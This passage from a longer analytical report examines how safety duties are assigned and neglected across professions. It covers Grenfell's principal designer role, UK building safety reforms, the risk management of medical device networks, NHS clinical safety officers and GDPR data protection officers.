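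With less than two weeks to go, the TMO still had no principal designer. In an email headed *Grenfell*, Williams (2015) asked Rydon to take the role or pass it to Studio E. She explained that Artelia could not do it because "their Professional Indemnity won't allow them". Rydon's contracts manager replied that Studio E was not set up to provide the service and that he wasn't sure Rydon was either. His superior then declined for Rydon, adding that on all its other contracts the old coordinator had become the principal designer. The following Monday, Williams wrote to Artelia that she was at a loss and asked for advice.

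According to Construction Management's *Grenfell*, a report of Williams's evidence to the Inquiry, she approached another consultancy, Bailey Garner. It was reluctant because it thought the role should go to a firm that had been there from the start. The TMO then became principal designer itself. It also turned down Artelia's offer to stay on as an adviser. Williams said an Artelia manager had told her the design was "fundamentally complete", so she expected only to put together the health and safety file, the record of a building's hazards that the owner keeps afterwards.

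By late October the outer wall was about 60% complete, but the design was still changing. That winter Harley asked Rydon for permission to replace one insulation product with another, and Rydon agreed without checking how the new material behaved in a fire. Rydon didn't tell the TMO, even though the TMO was by then legally the principal designer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the health and safety file was incomplete and inaccurate at the end of the project.

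Four firms refused the role of principal designer, so it went to the client, which knew the least about design but could not refuse because it had to make the appointment. A better appointment in October 2015 would probably not have saved the tower, because the panels had been chosen in 2014.

Professional indemnity insurance explains part of this. It pays compensation when a client sues a firm over a mistake in its work, and the Architects Registration Board expects practising architects to carry it. A policy covers only the services the insurer has agreed to, so a firm offered a new legal role has to find out whether its insurer will cover it and at what price. These policies are generally "claims made", meaning the policy in force when the claim arrives has to pay, even if the mistake is ten years old. A firm therefore goes on paying premiums for a risky role for years after the work ends.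 Breaching the CDM regulations can also be a crime, and insurance does not generally cover criminal fines.

The evidence about Artelia is fairly thin, since it comes from one sentence by a client repeating what she understood. Artelia may also have had another reason, because the law reserved the role for designers and Artelia was on the project to manage money and contracts. But if coordinators on Rydon's other projects were becoming principal designers, the legal restriction cannot have been much of an obstacle in practice. As far as the emails show, Rydon and Studio E refused less because of insurance than because they lacked the staff or procedures for the work. After the fire, insurers commonly raised premiums and excluded claims about cladding or fire safety, so an architect considering a safety role now has more reason to worry about cover than Studio E had in 2015.

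### What principal designers did

Grenfell was a single, unusually bad project. For a broader view, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the CDM regulations, paid the construction safety consultancy MPW R&R to run a survey. The invitation, published in BDC Magazine's *New construction industry research to broaden understanding* (2021), was open to anyone who had been a principal designer, held another CDM duty, or worked on a project with a principal designer. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, 849 people responded, and HSE published the results in June 2023 as research report RR1198.

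HSE's summary of *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* describes the typical principal designer as a small or medium-sized firm. The researchers listed twenty activities that the role might involve, and principal designers carried out thirteen of them on average. Their compliance with the role's legal functions varied. Of the respondents, 51% thought the role could bring high value to future projects, and another 21% thought it could bring moderate to high value.

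The average of thirteen is hard to interpret because a small extension may not need all twenty activities, and the average does not show whether the other seven were unnecessary, done by someone else or never done. The respondents chose to take part, and many had an interest in the role, which probably raised the scores for its value. Still, thirteen activities is well short of the reform's intention that one lead designer would plan, manage, monitor and coordinate safety throughout the design.

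One commentator on an earlier industry survey, reported in Construction Management, estimated that about a quarter of firms were behaving as the regulations intended. The rest were behaving as they had before, "by pulling in consultants from the safety arena". Martin Cox, head of CDM at the consultancy Pellings, was one of those consultants. He worked for architects as a CDM adviser, and said that they did not do very much on safety and that very few took on the role as intended.

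The 2015 reform therefore changed who held the title more than who did the work. Architects became principal designers and paid safety consultants to carry out the duties, much as English solicitors left conveyancing to their clerks. A solicitor could check a clerk's deeds, but an architect often hires a safety consultant because the consultant knows more. The architect is then legally responsible for the duties without knowing enough to judge whether the consultant has carried them out.

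Architects had several reasons to hold back from coordinating safety. The work takes time, earns little prestige, exposes a practice to claims and requires knowledge that much architectural training leaves out. Architects could also hire safety consultants, who had twenty years of experience and were looking for work after the 2015 regulations abolished their old title. A day of a consultant's time cost less than training a member of staff.

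*CDM a decade on*, by the International Institute of Risk and Safety Management (IIRSM), reports that HSE's later review concluded the 2015 regulations had substantially achieved many of their aims, with measurable improvements in coordination across the industry. The most significant concern was the principal designer role. Ten years after it began, people in the industry were still unsure what competence it required and exactly what it covered.

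### A safety manager for every tower block

Within weeks of the Grenfell fire, the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, to review the building regulations. Her final report, in May 2018, found widespread confusion about who was responsible for what. It proposed that the law name a dutyholder for every stage of a tall building's life, from design to occupation. Parliament put much of this into the Building Safety Act 2022.

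The Act's most important change was to give a new Building Safety Regulator the power to stop projects. The regulator oversees "higher-risk buildings", which for new blocks of flats means those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A developer cannot start to build one until the regulator has approved the design, and residents cannot move in until it has approved the finished building. At Grenfell, the contractor had treated the council's inspectors as helpers it was paying for. Under the Act, a contractor with an unfinished fire strategy risks not being allowed to build. The regulator is outside the chain of contracts, which makes its power harder for a developer to negotiate away.

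Regulations made under the same reforms created a second role called principal designer in October 2023. The CDM principal designer coordinates health and safety during design, while the new one plans, manages and monitors the design work so that the building will comply with the Building Regulations. One firm may hold both roles on a project. The new role applies to most building work, including ordinary houses, and makes someone responsible for whether the design complies, which each firm at Grenfell had left to the others. Designing Buildings' *Domestic projects in Wales* (2026) reports that Wales's own version of the rules took effect on 1 July 2026, and that by late August the institute for architectural technologists was reminding members that the rules covered work on people's homes.

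The bill that became the Act would also have required owners of tall blocks to appoint a building safety manager, a competent person who would look after fire and structural safety from day to day after construction. Inside Housing's *Government scraps building safety manager under raft of Building Safety Bill amendments* reports that ministers withdrew the requirement in 2022, while the bill was in the House of Lords. Many social landlords had already hired managers, at salaries of roughly £60,000 a year.

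Leaseholders, who own their flats on long leases and pay the building's owner for its upkeep, objected. The bill would have let landlords recover some of the cost of the managers through a new building safety charge. In a block of sixty flats with its own manager, the salary alone would cost each household £1,000 a year. Many leaseholders were already facing bills for dangerous cladding that they had not chosen. Michael Gove, the housing secretary, said he was dropping the requirement for managers "to help avoid unnecessary costs".

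The legal duty still rests with the "accountable person", usually the building's owner, who must make whatever arrangements are needed to meet the Act's requirements. But the obligation to have a competent person whose job was building safety disappeared. An owner can still employ a building safety manager, and can still pass safety costs to leaseholders through the ordinary service charge. A large housing association will probably keep its manager, but a company that owns one block may give the work to a managing agent who also handles cleaning and lift repairs.

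There is a fair case for the decision, because a named manager with no budget could have become a convenient person to blame, and it makes sense to put the duty on the organisation that can pay for repairs. However, the TMO had relied on a single fire risk assessor for its whole estate, and Moore-Bick criticised his lack of qualifications and experience. Requiring a competent manager was meant to prevent such appointments, but the Act as passed leaves the owner to judge what is good enough.

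Of the five questions drawn from Abbott and the studies that followed him, the one about who can insure or price the risk best predicted these outcomes. Firms that could decline the principal designer's role did so because of what it would cost them in insurance or staff. Ministers dropped the safety manager when leaseholders objected to the price. In both cases the legal duty ended up with a party that could not refuse it, the client at Grenfell and the owner under the Act. Artelia was concerned about liability and the leaseholders about a salary, but both cases left one fewer competent person in the chain of responsibility.

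Knowing which occupation the law named helped predict who would hold the title of principal designer, but little else. The 2015 reform was based on the assumption that people with power over the drawings would take charge of safety. That power made the job possible but not attractive. Asking who had the knowledge was a better way to predict who would do the work, and it pointed back to the safety consultants.

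### The regulator, the fire engineers and the prosecutors in 2026

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that fire engineers had the relevant knowledge but little power. It recommended making fire engineering a recognised and regulated profession with protected status, and requiring a fire safety strategy for every higher-risk building. These changes would make it much harder for a contractor to do without a fire engineer, as Rydon did, and would give fire engineers a jurisdiction backed by law.

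The panel also wanted a named individual to answer for the design. According to the law firm Beale & Co, it recommended that each application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building include a statement from a senior manager of the principal designer, confirming that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the building safe. This would help prevent companies from holding the role in name only. It would also make the role less attractive to architects and more expensive to insure. Thouria Istephan, an architect on the panel, said she made "no apologies" for the new burdens.

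Government policy was still changing in late 2026. Designing Buildings' *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser* (2026) reports that in October the housing ministry appointed an independent chief construction adviser and, on the same day, announced the start of a levy to pay for building safety. A new bill would put more pressure on owners to repair unsafe blocks and make it easier for them to recover the cost from other firms, according to Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist*. As in 2022, the duty would stay with the owner. In December the government began an independent review of the whole system, including the regulator's own operation, according to Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026).

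The criminal process has moved much more slowly. On 30 September 2026, more than nine years after the Grenfell fire, police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 54 people and 20 companies and other organisations. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the housing ministry and the local council among them, so the suspects include bodies that wrote and enforced the rules. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that the possible offences also include fraud and misconduct in public office, and that prosecutors have promised to decide before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027.

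It is not yet clear which occupation, if any, will bear the criminal blame for Grenfell. In Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*, lawyers expect the cases to be hard to build because there are many possible defendants, with complicated chains of responsibility between them. Prosecutors have to prove a case against each defendant separately, whereas an inquiry can criticise twenty organisations for contributing to one disaster. A defendant at Grenfell can also point to two or three other firms whose contracts gave them the same duty.

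## Who took on the risk when medical devices joined hospital networks?

Hospitals faced a more technical case of divided responsibility when they began connecting medical devices to their computer networks. The manufacturer of a ventilator or an infusion pump tests it as a single product for a stated purpose before selling it. The hospital then connects it to a network that also carries X-ray images, patient records and staff email, and includes equipment from many other companies. Usually nobody has tested that particular combination of device and network.

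*Risikomanagement für medizinische Netzwerke in der Intensiv- und Notfallmedizin*, written in 2013 by Ahlbrandt, Röhrig and colleagues for German societies of intensive care doctors and biomedical engineers, describes four failures that happened in hospitals. In one case, staff connected a ventilator to the unit's information system to collect its readings. Each time the system requested data, the ventilator started a new process without freeing the memory used by the last one. Eventually the memory overflowed and the ventilator shut down, with no error message or alarm. In another unit, nurses relied on a program that displayed alarms from syringe pumps in distant rooms. The program lost several alarms, and the nurses responded late. Elsewhere, a broken router flooded a network with traffic and disturbed the devices on it.

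Clinical engineers and IT staff each had half of the knowledge needed to prevent such failures. Clinical engineers, who maintain and repair a hospital's devices, know what happens to a patient when a ventilator stops. IT staff know how the network carries data and how it fails. Their habits also conflict, because IT staff protect computers by updating them often, while clinical engineers try to keep a device exactly as the manufacturer approved it. The fourth German case arose from this conflict. Manufacturers' rules usually prevent hospitals from updating the operating system on patient monitors or adding a virus scanner. One hospital nevertheless linked its central monitoring stations to the general network so that doctors could see the readings from their office. A worm that struck during maintenance of the X-ray archive then infected the stations.

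It is hard to say how common such failures were. Between 2005 and 2010 the German device regulator received 3,788 reports that it attributed to faulty design, and it classed 813 of them as software faults. It did not count network problems separately, and Ahlbrandt and colleagues suspect that hospitals rarely reported them. If a network fault stops a ventilator, the nurse will probably report it as a faulty ventilator.

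Legal responsibility depended on who had assembled the network. If a manufacturer supplied a closed monitoring system and the hospital used only approved parts, the manufacturer remained responsible. According to Ahlbrandt and colleagues, a hospital that connected devices from several suppliers took on something like a manufacturer's responsibility for the whole network. Few hospitals had staff assigned to that role.

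### A risk manager for the network

In October 2010, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, proposed a remedy for networks that no single manufacturer takes responsibility for. Its standard, *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010), usually known as IEC 80001-1, applies from when a hospital considers connecting a device it has acquired, and for as long as the network is in use.

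The standard gives the main duty to the hospital's top management, who must set the policy, provide money and qualified staff, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Management also appoints a medical IT-network risk manager, who gathers information from the clinical staff, clinical engineers, IT department and manufacturers, and reports to management. According to Ahlbrandt and colleagues, the risk manager also decides whether a device may join the network and on what conditions, and so has the authority to stop a connection.

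Suppose a hospital wants pump alarms to appear on a screen at the nurses' station. The risk manager first writes down what the connection is for and how the nurses will use it. The group then lists what could go wrong, such as a lost alarm, and estimates how likely it is and how badly it could hurt a patient. They choose a precaution, such as requiring every pump to keep sounding its alarm in the patient's room whatever the screen shows. They then compare the remaining risk with management's policy and record the decision in a risk management file. If the hospital later replaces the pumps or the network equipment, they must repeat the process.

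The hospital can make a responsibility agreement with its suppliers for the parts of this work that it can't do alone. The agreement names the person in charge of risk management, lists the devices and the technical documents each manufacturer must supply, and sets out who will deal with an incident. It is similar to the matrix of responsibilities that Rydon never drew up at Grenfell. Later guidance, ISO's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014), recommends that such agreements cover the network's whole life and include ordinary IT suppliers as well as device manufacturers.

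The risk manager resembles the community health workers in Kellogg's study, who carried information between doctors and lawyers, but, unlike them, has a formal mandate and a veto. The design makes sense given the German cases, because a group with a nurse, a clinical engineer and a network specialist could have asked how the ventilator responded to repeated data requests, although only its manufacturer could have answered.

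### Why hospitals struggled to apply it

The standard was voluntary, but Ahlbrandt and colleagues report that it left many hospitals unsure of their responsibilities and worried about liability. Careful records of network hazards would be evidence that a hospital knew about them, and a hospital that ignored the standard might have to explain why. The position paper was partly meant to calm these fears.

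The size of hospital networks was a greater obstacle. A medium-sized hospital has thousands of connected items, and one hospital group expected medical devices to make up half of them by 2015. Ahlbrandt and colleagues thought it unrealistic, perhaps impossible, to apply the standard to a whole hospital at once. They advised dividing the network into smaller parts, naming someone responsible for each, and starting with whichever part a new project needed. This still required extra staff and paperwork at the start of a project, but they thought it worthwhile because it would prevent or reduce problems later in the same project and save money by the next one at the latest. The standard also sets separate goals for patient safety, network effectiveness and data security, so each connection required three risk analyses, each with its own limits.

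The risk manager also depended on information that other companies held. A separate standard for electrical medical equipment required device manufacturers to disclose how a product communicates and what risks remain. Suppliers of ordinary IT systems had no such obligation, and many had never assessed those risks. They released new versions often, and a complete compatibility list would have required testing every version of every product against every other. A hospital's risk manager could therefore have a veto but lack the information needed to decide when to use it.

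The IEC replaced the 2010 text in September 2021. The new edition covers health software and data as well as networks that include medical devices, and renames the central role the health IT risk manager. It takes its vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO 81001-1. *Pathways, technology and the patient* (MacMahon and Richardson, 2023) sets out the roles in that standard. Top management is accountable overall. A system owner must make sure that a product suits the hospital before the hospital acquires it, an integrator handles the technical connection, an implementer trains the staff and fits the product to their work, and an administrator keeps it running. Each tells the next what they know about hazards. Most of the positions in the discharge example would fit this scheme, but the developer whose model the software firm rents would not.

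The revision doesn't seem to have made the standard easier to use. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, describes many of the revised standard's requirements as too banal, too abstract or too complicated, and prefers the older editions. One requirement refers the reader to a second, which refers to a third. Another requires a process to ensure a communication mechanism, which an auditor could hardly check. The institute sells help with such standards, so it benefits if they seem difficult, but its examples are specific.

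Most of the evidence on how many hospitals adopted the standard is indirect. NHS guidance in England still refers hospitals to it, alongside the health service's own rules. Its strongest expert supporters in Germany recommended only partial use, and hospitals will generally fund other needs before a voluntary standard that requires new staff.

Hospitals also had to decide how clinical engineering and IT would share responsibility. Some American hospital groups moved clinical engineering under the chief information officer, who already ran IT. One manager could then settle disputes over updates, but the engineers' knowledge of patients could count for less in a department used to judging itself by whether systems were running. Other hospitals kept the departments separate. Their clinical engineers kept the list of devices and dealt with manufacturers, while IT staff put the devices on separate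 sections of the network behind their own firewalls. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, isolated devices in this way. Isolation suits both departments because it limits the spread of a worm without requiring changes to the devices, but it does not prevent a ventilator from crashing when an authorised system requests data from it.

### Cybersecurity duties move to the manufacturer

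The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the country, issued guidance in 2014 and 2016 that described cybersecurity as a responsibility shared among manufacturers, hospitals and others. In practice, a hospital that learned of a weakness in a pump often had to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and the manufacturer could argue that a properly protected network would have kept attackers out.

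Congress ended part of this argument in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company applying to sell such a device has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, along with a software bill of materials, which lists all the device's software components, including those written by others. The company must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and must provide updates, including urgent ones for critical weaknesses. The FDA can reject an application that lacks these things, and failing to maintain the security processes also breaches the Act.

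The duty moved to manufacturers mainly because they controlled the software. A hospital is not allowed to rewrite a pump's software, and in many cases can't even install a standard security update without the manufacturer's approval. Hospitals also lacked information about what software their devices contained. In 2019 the FDA warned about flaws in old networking software that several manufacturers had built into their products, including an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine. A hospital without a list of components could not tell which of its devices were affected.

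Cost and enforcement both favored placing the duty on manufacturers. A manufacturer can fix a weakness once for every customer and spread the expense over its sales, whereas thousands of hospitals would each have to work around it. The FDA could also enforce the duty through its existing review of applications to sell devices, while it has little power over how hospitals run their networks. The section therefore needed no new occupation or inspectorate. It strengthened the position of security engineers at device companies, because a product that failed their checks might not reach the market.

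Hospitals kept much of the work. Section 524B doesn't apply to devices already on the market unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application, and hospitals use some devices for fifteen years or more. Someone still has to install each update, which can mean taking a pump away from a ward. Hospitals also still have to deal with faults caused by combinations of products rather than by an attacker.

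The same reasoning applies to just part of the discharge tool. Only the developer can change the model, and one assurance about updates would serve every customer, which is a good argument for making the developer responsible for providing it. But neither the developer nor any other supplier can know that a particular hospital records penicillin reactions on a drug chart.

### England names a clinician

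In England, both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it must appoint a clinical safety officer. The National Health Service (NHS) set these requirements in two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for deploying organisations, which it introduced in 2009 and last updated in 2018. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration.

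The manufacturer's officer identifies how the product could harm patients, records these hazards in a log and writes a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to release. One safety case serves all the manufacturer's customers. Each deployer's officer then has to assess the product as their own organisation will use it, even if another hospital has already done so. For the discharge tool, the software firm's officer would record that a draft might omit an allergy and what the firm had done about it. The hospital's officer would find out where staff record allergies and whether the tool receives them. Both officers would have to review their assessments after an update.

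The deployer can ask to see the manufacturer's safety case. Under ISO 14971 alone, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer doesn't have to share its files or employ a clinical safety officer, according to NHS guidance. The standards also cover software that doesn't qualify as a medical device.

On paper, this arrangement is one of the most complete answers in any industry to the problem of many hands. It names a qualified person on each side of the sale, makes both examine the product in its actual setting, and requires one to show their work to the other. Clinicians, unlike architects under the building regulations, could also claim the subject as an extension of their own, since medicine already has concepts of patient harm.

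### What NHS organisations could document

Nobody knew whether hospitals were following the standards, because no central body collected the information. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in February and March 2025. They asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used and how many of those had the required safety documents. Most of the organisations were trusts, which run hospitals, mental health and ambulance services, and the others were integrated care boards, which plan local care.

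Of the 204 replies, 178 gave a number of deployments, for a total of 14,747. A product used at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments because each hospital has to make its own assessment. Fewer organisations could say what documents they held, and the number who answered varied by question, so the percentages below don't add up to exactly 100.

| Safety documents held | Share of deployments | Deployments with an answer |
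|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

In the median organisation, 25.6% of technologies had both documents. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance and sixteen reported none. The largest trust to comply fully had 50 technologies, and more than half of the organisations that replied had 50 or fewer, so the standards are not impossible to meet.

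The 70% of these technologies with missing documents are not necessarily unsafe. Many are old systems that have run for years without known trouble, and clinical safety officers' professional network has argued that their risk is probably lower. Oskrochi and colleagues respond that faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in how one supplier's software mapped medical codes gave wrong heart risk scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A safety case doesn't guarantee safety, because a trust may hold one copied from a template, and the study did not assess quality. The often-quoted figure of more than 10,000 unassured technologies is an extrapolation to all 14,747 from the 8,536 with an answer.

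The counts are unreliable. Some trusts reported three technologies and one reported 1,115, a difference that reflects how they read the question more than what equipment they have. One counted only its five main record systems. Organisations that define the standards narrowly leave out systems they have never assessed, so the true compliance rate may well be lower. The authors also have some stake in the subject. Oskrochi is head of safety at the company Curistica, and Roy-Highley is medical director at another company, Unbound, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. But the numbers came from the hospitals, which had little reason to make themselves look worse.

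### Why a named officer was not enough

Several trusts explained their figures. One did not ask for the manufacturer's document when buying because it thought suppliers should provide it by default. Another began clinical safety work only in 2022 and left out everything older. Others looked at old systems only after a serious incident or during an upgrade.

Clinical safety officers had very little time for the role. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) summarises a follow-up study of the same organisations, which found an average of about one full-time officer in each. Trusts averaged 1.3 officers and 107 technologies, or roughly eighty technologies for each full-time post. That ratio understates each officer's workload, because most did the work on top of another job. In eleven organisations the officer was a senior leader, such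 as the chief nurse or an associate medical director, who had standing but hardly any spare time. Training typically took nine to twelve hours, much of it online.

Officers also lacked the authority to stop a system. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a May 2026 report from England's health safety investigator, examined hospital software for prescribing drugs and recording doses. NHS England staff told the investigators that the officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", while the trust's executives decide whether to go ahead. Some interviewees thought the boundary between these responsibilities was unclear. In Abbott's terms, the officer has advisory control, which is weaker than the veto that the 2010 network standard gave its risk manager.

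The advice often came too late to matter. A temporary project team usually chose the product and then disbanded. Some manufacturers would not show their safety documents until the hospital had signed the contract, and some wanted a confidentiality agreement even then. After the purchase, officers found they had no leverage. An upgrade might come with a short note of the changes instead of a revised safety case.

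Hospitals can configure most prescribing systems, for instance by changing which drugs trigger a warning. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that they were responsible for safety only until a hospital did this, and that the hospital owned the risk afterwards. Because nearly every hospital has to configure the product before using it, this view leaves the manufacturer responsible for a version that hardly anybody uses. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve any change to safety-critical software, including its configuration.

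One of HSSIB's examples resembles the invented discharge letter. Staff recording an allergy to penicillin sometimes picked penicillamine, an unrelated drug next to it in an alphabetical list. The prescribing system then gave no warning, and some patients received penicillin, at least one of whom died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but hospitals received no national alert until 2025. No hospital's officer could redesign the list for everyone, and HSSIB found that such warnings spread mainly through informal networks.

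No one enforced the standards. NHS England, which owns them, received no reports on whether trusts followed them. Its staff thought that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was checking. The commission told HSSIB that it could ask for the documents but did not enforce the standards. Companies applying to join the NHS's approved list of suppliers declare their own compliance, and the body that runs the list does not verify it, but hospitals tended to assume that listed products were safe. Trust staff pointed out that failing to meet the mandatory information governance standards did have consequences.

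The legal duty was also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they describe the standards as legal requirements. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, health organisations only have to "have regard to" the standards, so an organisation can consider a standard and decide that other work is more urgent. The NHS's standard contract, however, does require organisations to follow them.

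### The 2026 review

Parliament has since changed the law so that future standards can require organisations to comply (from July 2025) and bind IT suppliers directly (from February 2026). Neither change strengthens the 2018 versions until NHS England revises them.

It began that review in December 2024 and held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Focus groups held beforehand, which included manufacturers, wanted the standards to remain mandatory. They also wanted clearer consequences for ignoring the standards and adequate coverage of AI, which the 2018 texts lack. In *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) complain that some suppliers rush products to market and treat the safety documents as an afterthought. They want hospital leaders to demand the evidence before buying.

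In its consultation, NHS England asks whether the standards should keep the role of clinical safety officer, whether officers need protected time, and whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to qualify. Opening the role to non-clinicians would bring in engineers and safety specialists, who may understand software better than a nurse or doctor with two days' training. It would also reduce clinicians' control over the work, and an officer without clinical registration might find it harder to contradict a medical director.

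HSSIB has recommended that the Care Quality Commission include DCB0160 in its inspections of prescribing software, and that someone outside the hospitals check compliance with the national standards. HSSIB could not find out how anyone would monitor the new duty to comply. The existing standards expire after July 2027, so NHS England has to reissue them under the stronger law by then or let them lapse.

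## What happened when the law created data protection officers?

England's clinical safety officers had little time to do the job, and nobody enforced the standards that created the role. The European Union gave data protection officers the protections that clinical safety officers lacked. Data protection officers advise an organisation on how it uses personal information and monitor whether it follows the law. They have a legal right to be consulted, to receive enough resources and to report to top management, and their employer may not dismiss them for doing the job. Regulators can fine organisations that break these rules. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer, so the role is a good test of what legal protection adds to an adviser's influence.

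### An adviser whom the law protects

The role comes from Articles 37 to 39 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and some on the "processors" that handle data for it. In the discharge example, the hospital is the controller and the software firm is a processor.

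Article 37 requires three kinds of organisation to have an officer. The first is public authorities, except courts acting as courts. The second is organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, such as advertising networks that follow people across websites. The third is organisations whose core activities involve large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organisations can share one.

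Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every question about personal data, and to provide the resources and access the work requires. The organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out the tasks, or penalise the officer for carrying them out. The officer may also hold another job if the two do not conflict.

Under Article 39, the officer informs and advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, and deals with the regulator. The officer also advises on data protection impact assessments, the written analyses that an organisation must make before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. A hospital that planned to send every patient's notes to a language model would normally need such an assessment.

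These tasks don't give the officer the power to make decisions. The organisation carries out the assessment, chooses whether to accept the officer's advice, and pays the fine if it breaks the law. The maximum fine for breaching the three articles themselves is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Abbott's terms the officer has advisory control, but here a statute obliges the organisation to ask for the advice.

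### German law and American practice

Long before the GDPR, Germany's federal data protection act of 1977 required companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer. Supporters argued that someone inside a business understood its particular problems and could react faster than a state authority. A 1995 EU directive let other countries copy the idea by excusing companies with an officer from registering their data processing with the regulator. Sweden and the Netherlands made the appointment voluntary. The GDPR then made it compulsory across the EU for some organisations, depending on what they do with data. Germany also kept a rule based on staff numbers, which now covers any company where at least 20 people constantly work with automated processing of personal data.

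American companies created a similar position without such a law. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders, and later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom for their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The American officers they interviewed often had senior rank, access to the board and a say in the design of new products.

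Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this standing partly to uncertainty. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them beforehand. State laws also began to require companies to tell customers about data breaches, so a mistake could become a public scandal. Executives needed someone to judge what customers would tolerate, which a checklist could not do. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, privacy staff spent more of their effort showing that they complied. German officers had influence similar to the Americans', although their role was established by statute.

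Because the interviewees were leaders at large companies, the study shows how much influence a privacy officer can have, but it probably overstates how much most had. It also counts against the idea that a legal mandate creates standing by itself. The American officers were useful to executives who feared a risk whose cost they could not estimate, which is close to the fifth question drawn from Abbott.

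### What regulators found in 2023

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities jointly investigated how the role was working. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers.

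Only twelve organisations admitted that they had no officer although the law required one. Some of them said their officer had resigned and they could not find another. The EDPB thought it highly unlikely that these were the only cases, and earlier national checks support that view. Ireland's regulator had identified 77 public bodies as potentially non-compliant after a review in 2020, and France's had ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer in May 2022.

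Time was a more common difficulty, as only 46% of officers in the median country worked full time in the role. When authorities questioned private organisations, respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient 91% of the time, compared with 66% for public organisations. Officers in the public sector were also about half as likely to have a budget (27% against 57%). The law therefore seems to have worked less well in the public sector, even though public bodies must always appoint an officer. Some countries do not allow their regulator to fine public bodies, which gives those bodies less reason to pay for a good officer.

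Many officers had taken over tasks that were the organisation's responsibility, which left them checking their own work. On average across countries, 36% of respondents reported that the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, on which the officer is supposed to give independent advice. About 21% reported that the officer took part in decisions on how to use personal data, and 20% that the officer was responsible for the lawfulness of that use. Perhaps managers found it convenient to leave these tasks to someone who understood the rules.

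The replies also differ according to who filled in the questionnaire:

| Reply | From organisations | From officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is involved in data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

The gap is an imprecise measure of how much employers overrated themselves. Most authorities questioned either organisations or officers, so the two columns mostly describe different countries. The EDPB also notes that respondents may have understood "involved" in different ways.

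Officers seem to lose influence mainly because projects go ahead without them, and less because managers reject their advice. About 85% of officers were fairly satisfied with how their organisation followed their opinions, including 38% who described it as "good", but only a fifth said they were involved every time. About 17% of respondents did not expect the officer to report to top management at all, and the most common answer was once or twice a year.

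Ten regulators were broadly satisfied, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low or insufficient. The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), calls the results "encouraging" but adds that too many officers were still badly placed. Employers supplied most of the answers, so the more negative assessments deserve some extra weight. At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job, but an employer that had done so would have had good reason not to mention it.

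### An independent officer cannot also decide

Courts and regulators have had to decide which other jobs an officer may hold. X-FAB, a chip manufacturer in Dresden, removed its officer because of the risk of a conflict of interest, as he also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff. He sued. In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR allows an officer to have other duties, but that a conflict may exist if those duties would lead the officer to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must decide this case by case, considering the organisation's structure. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against the employee because a works council decides which staff data to request from the employer and what to do with them.

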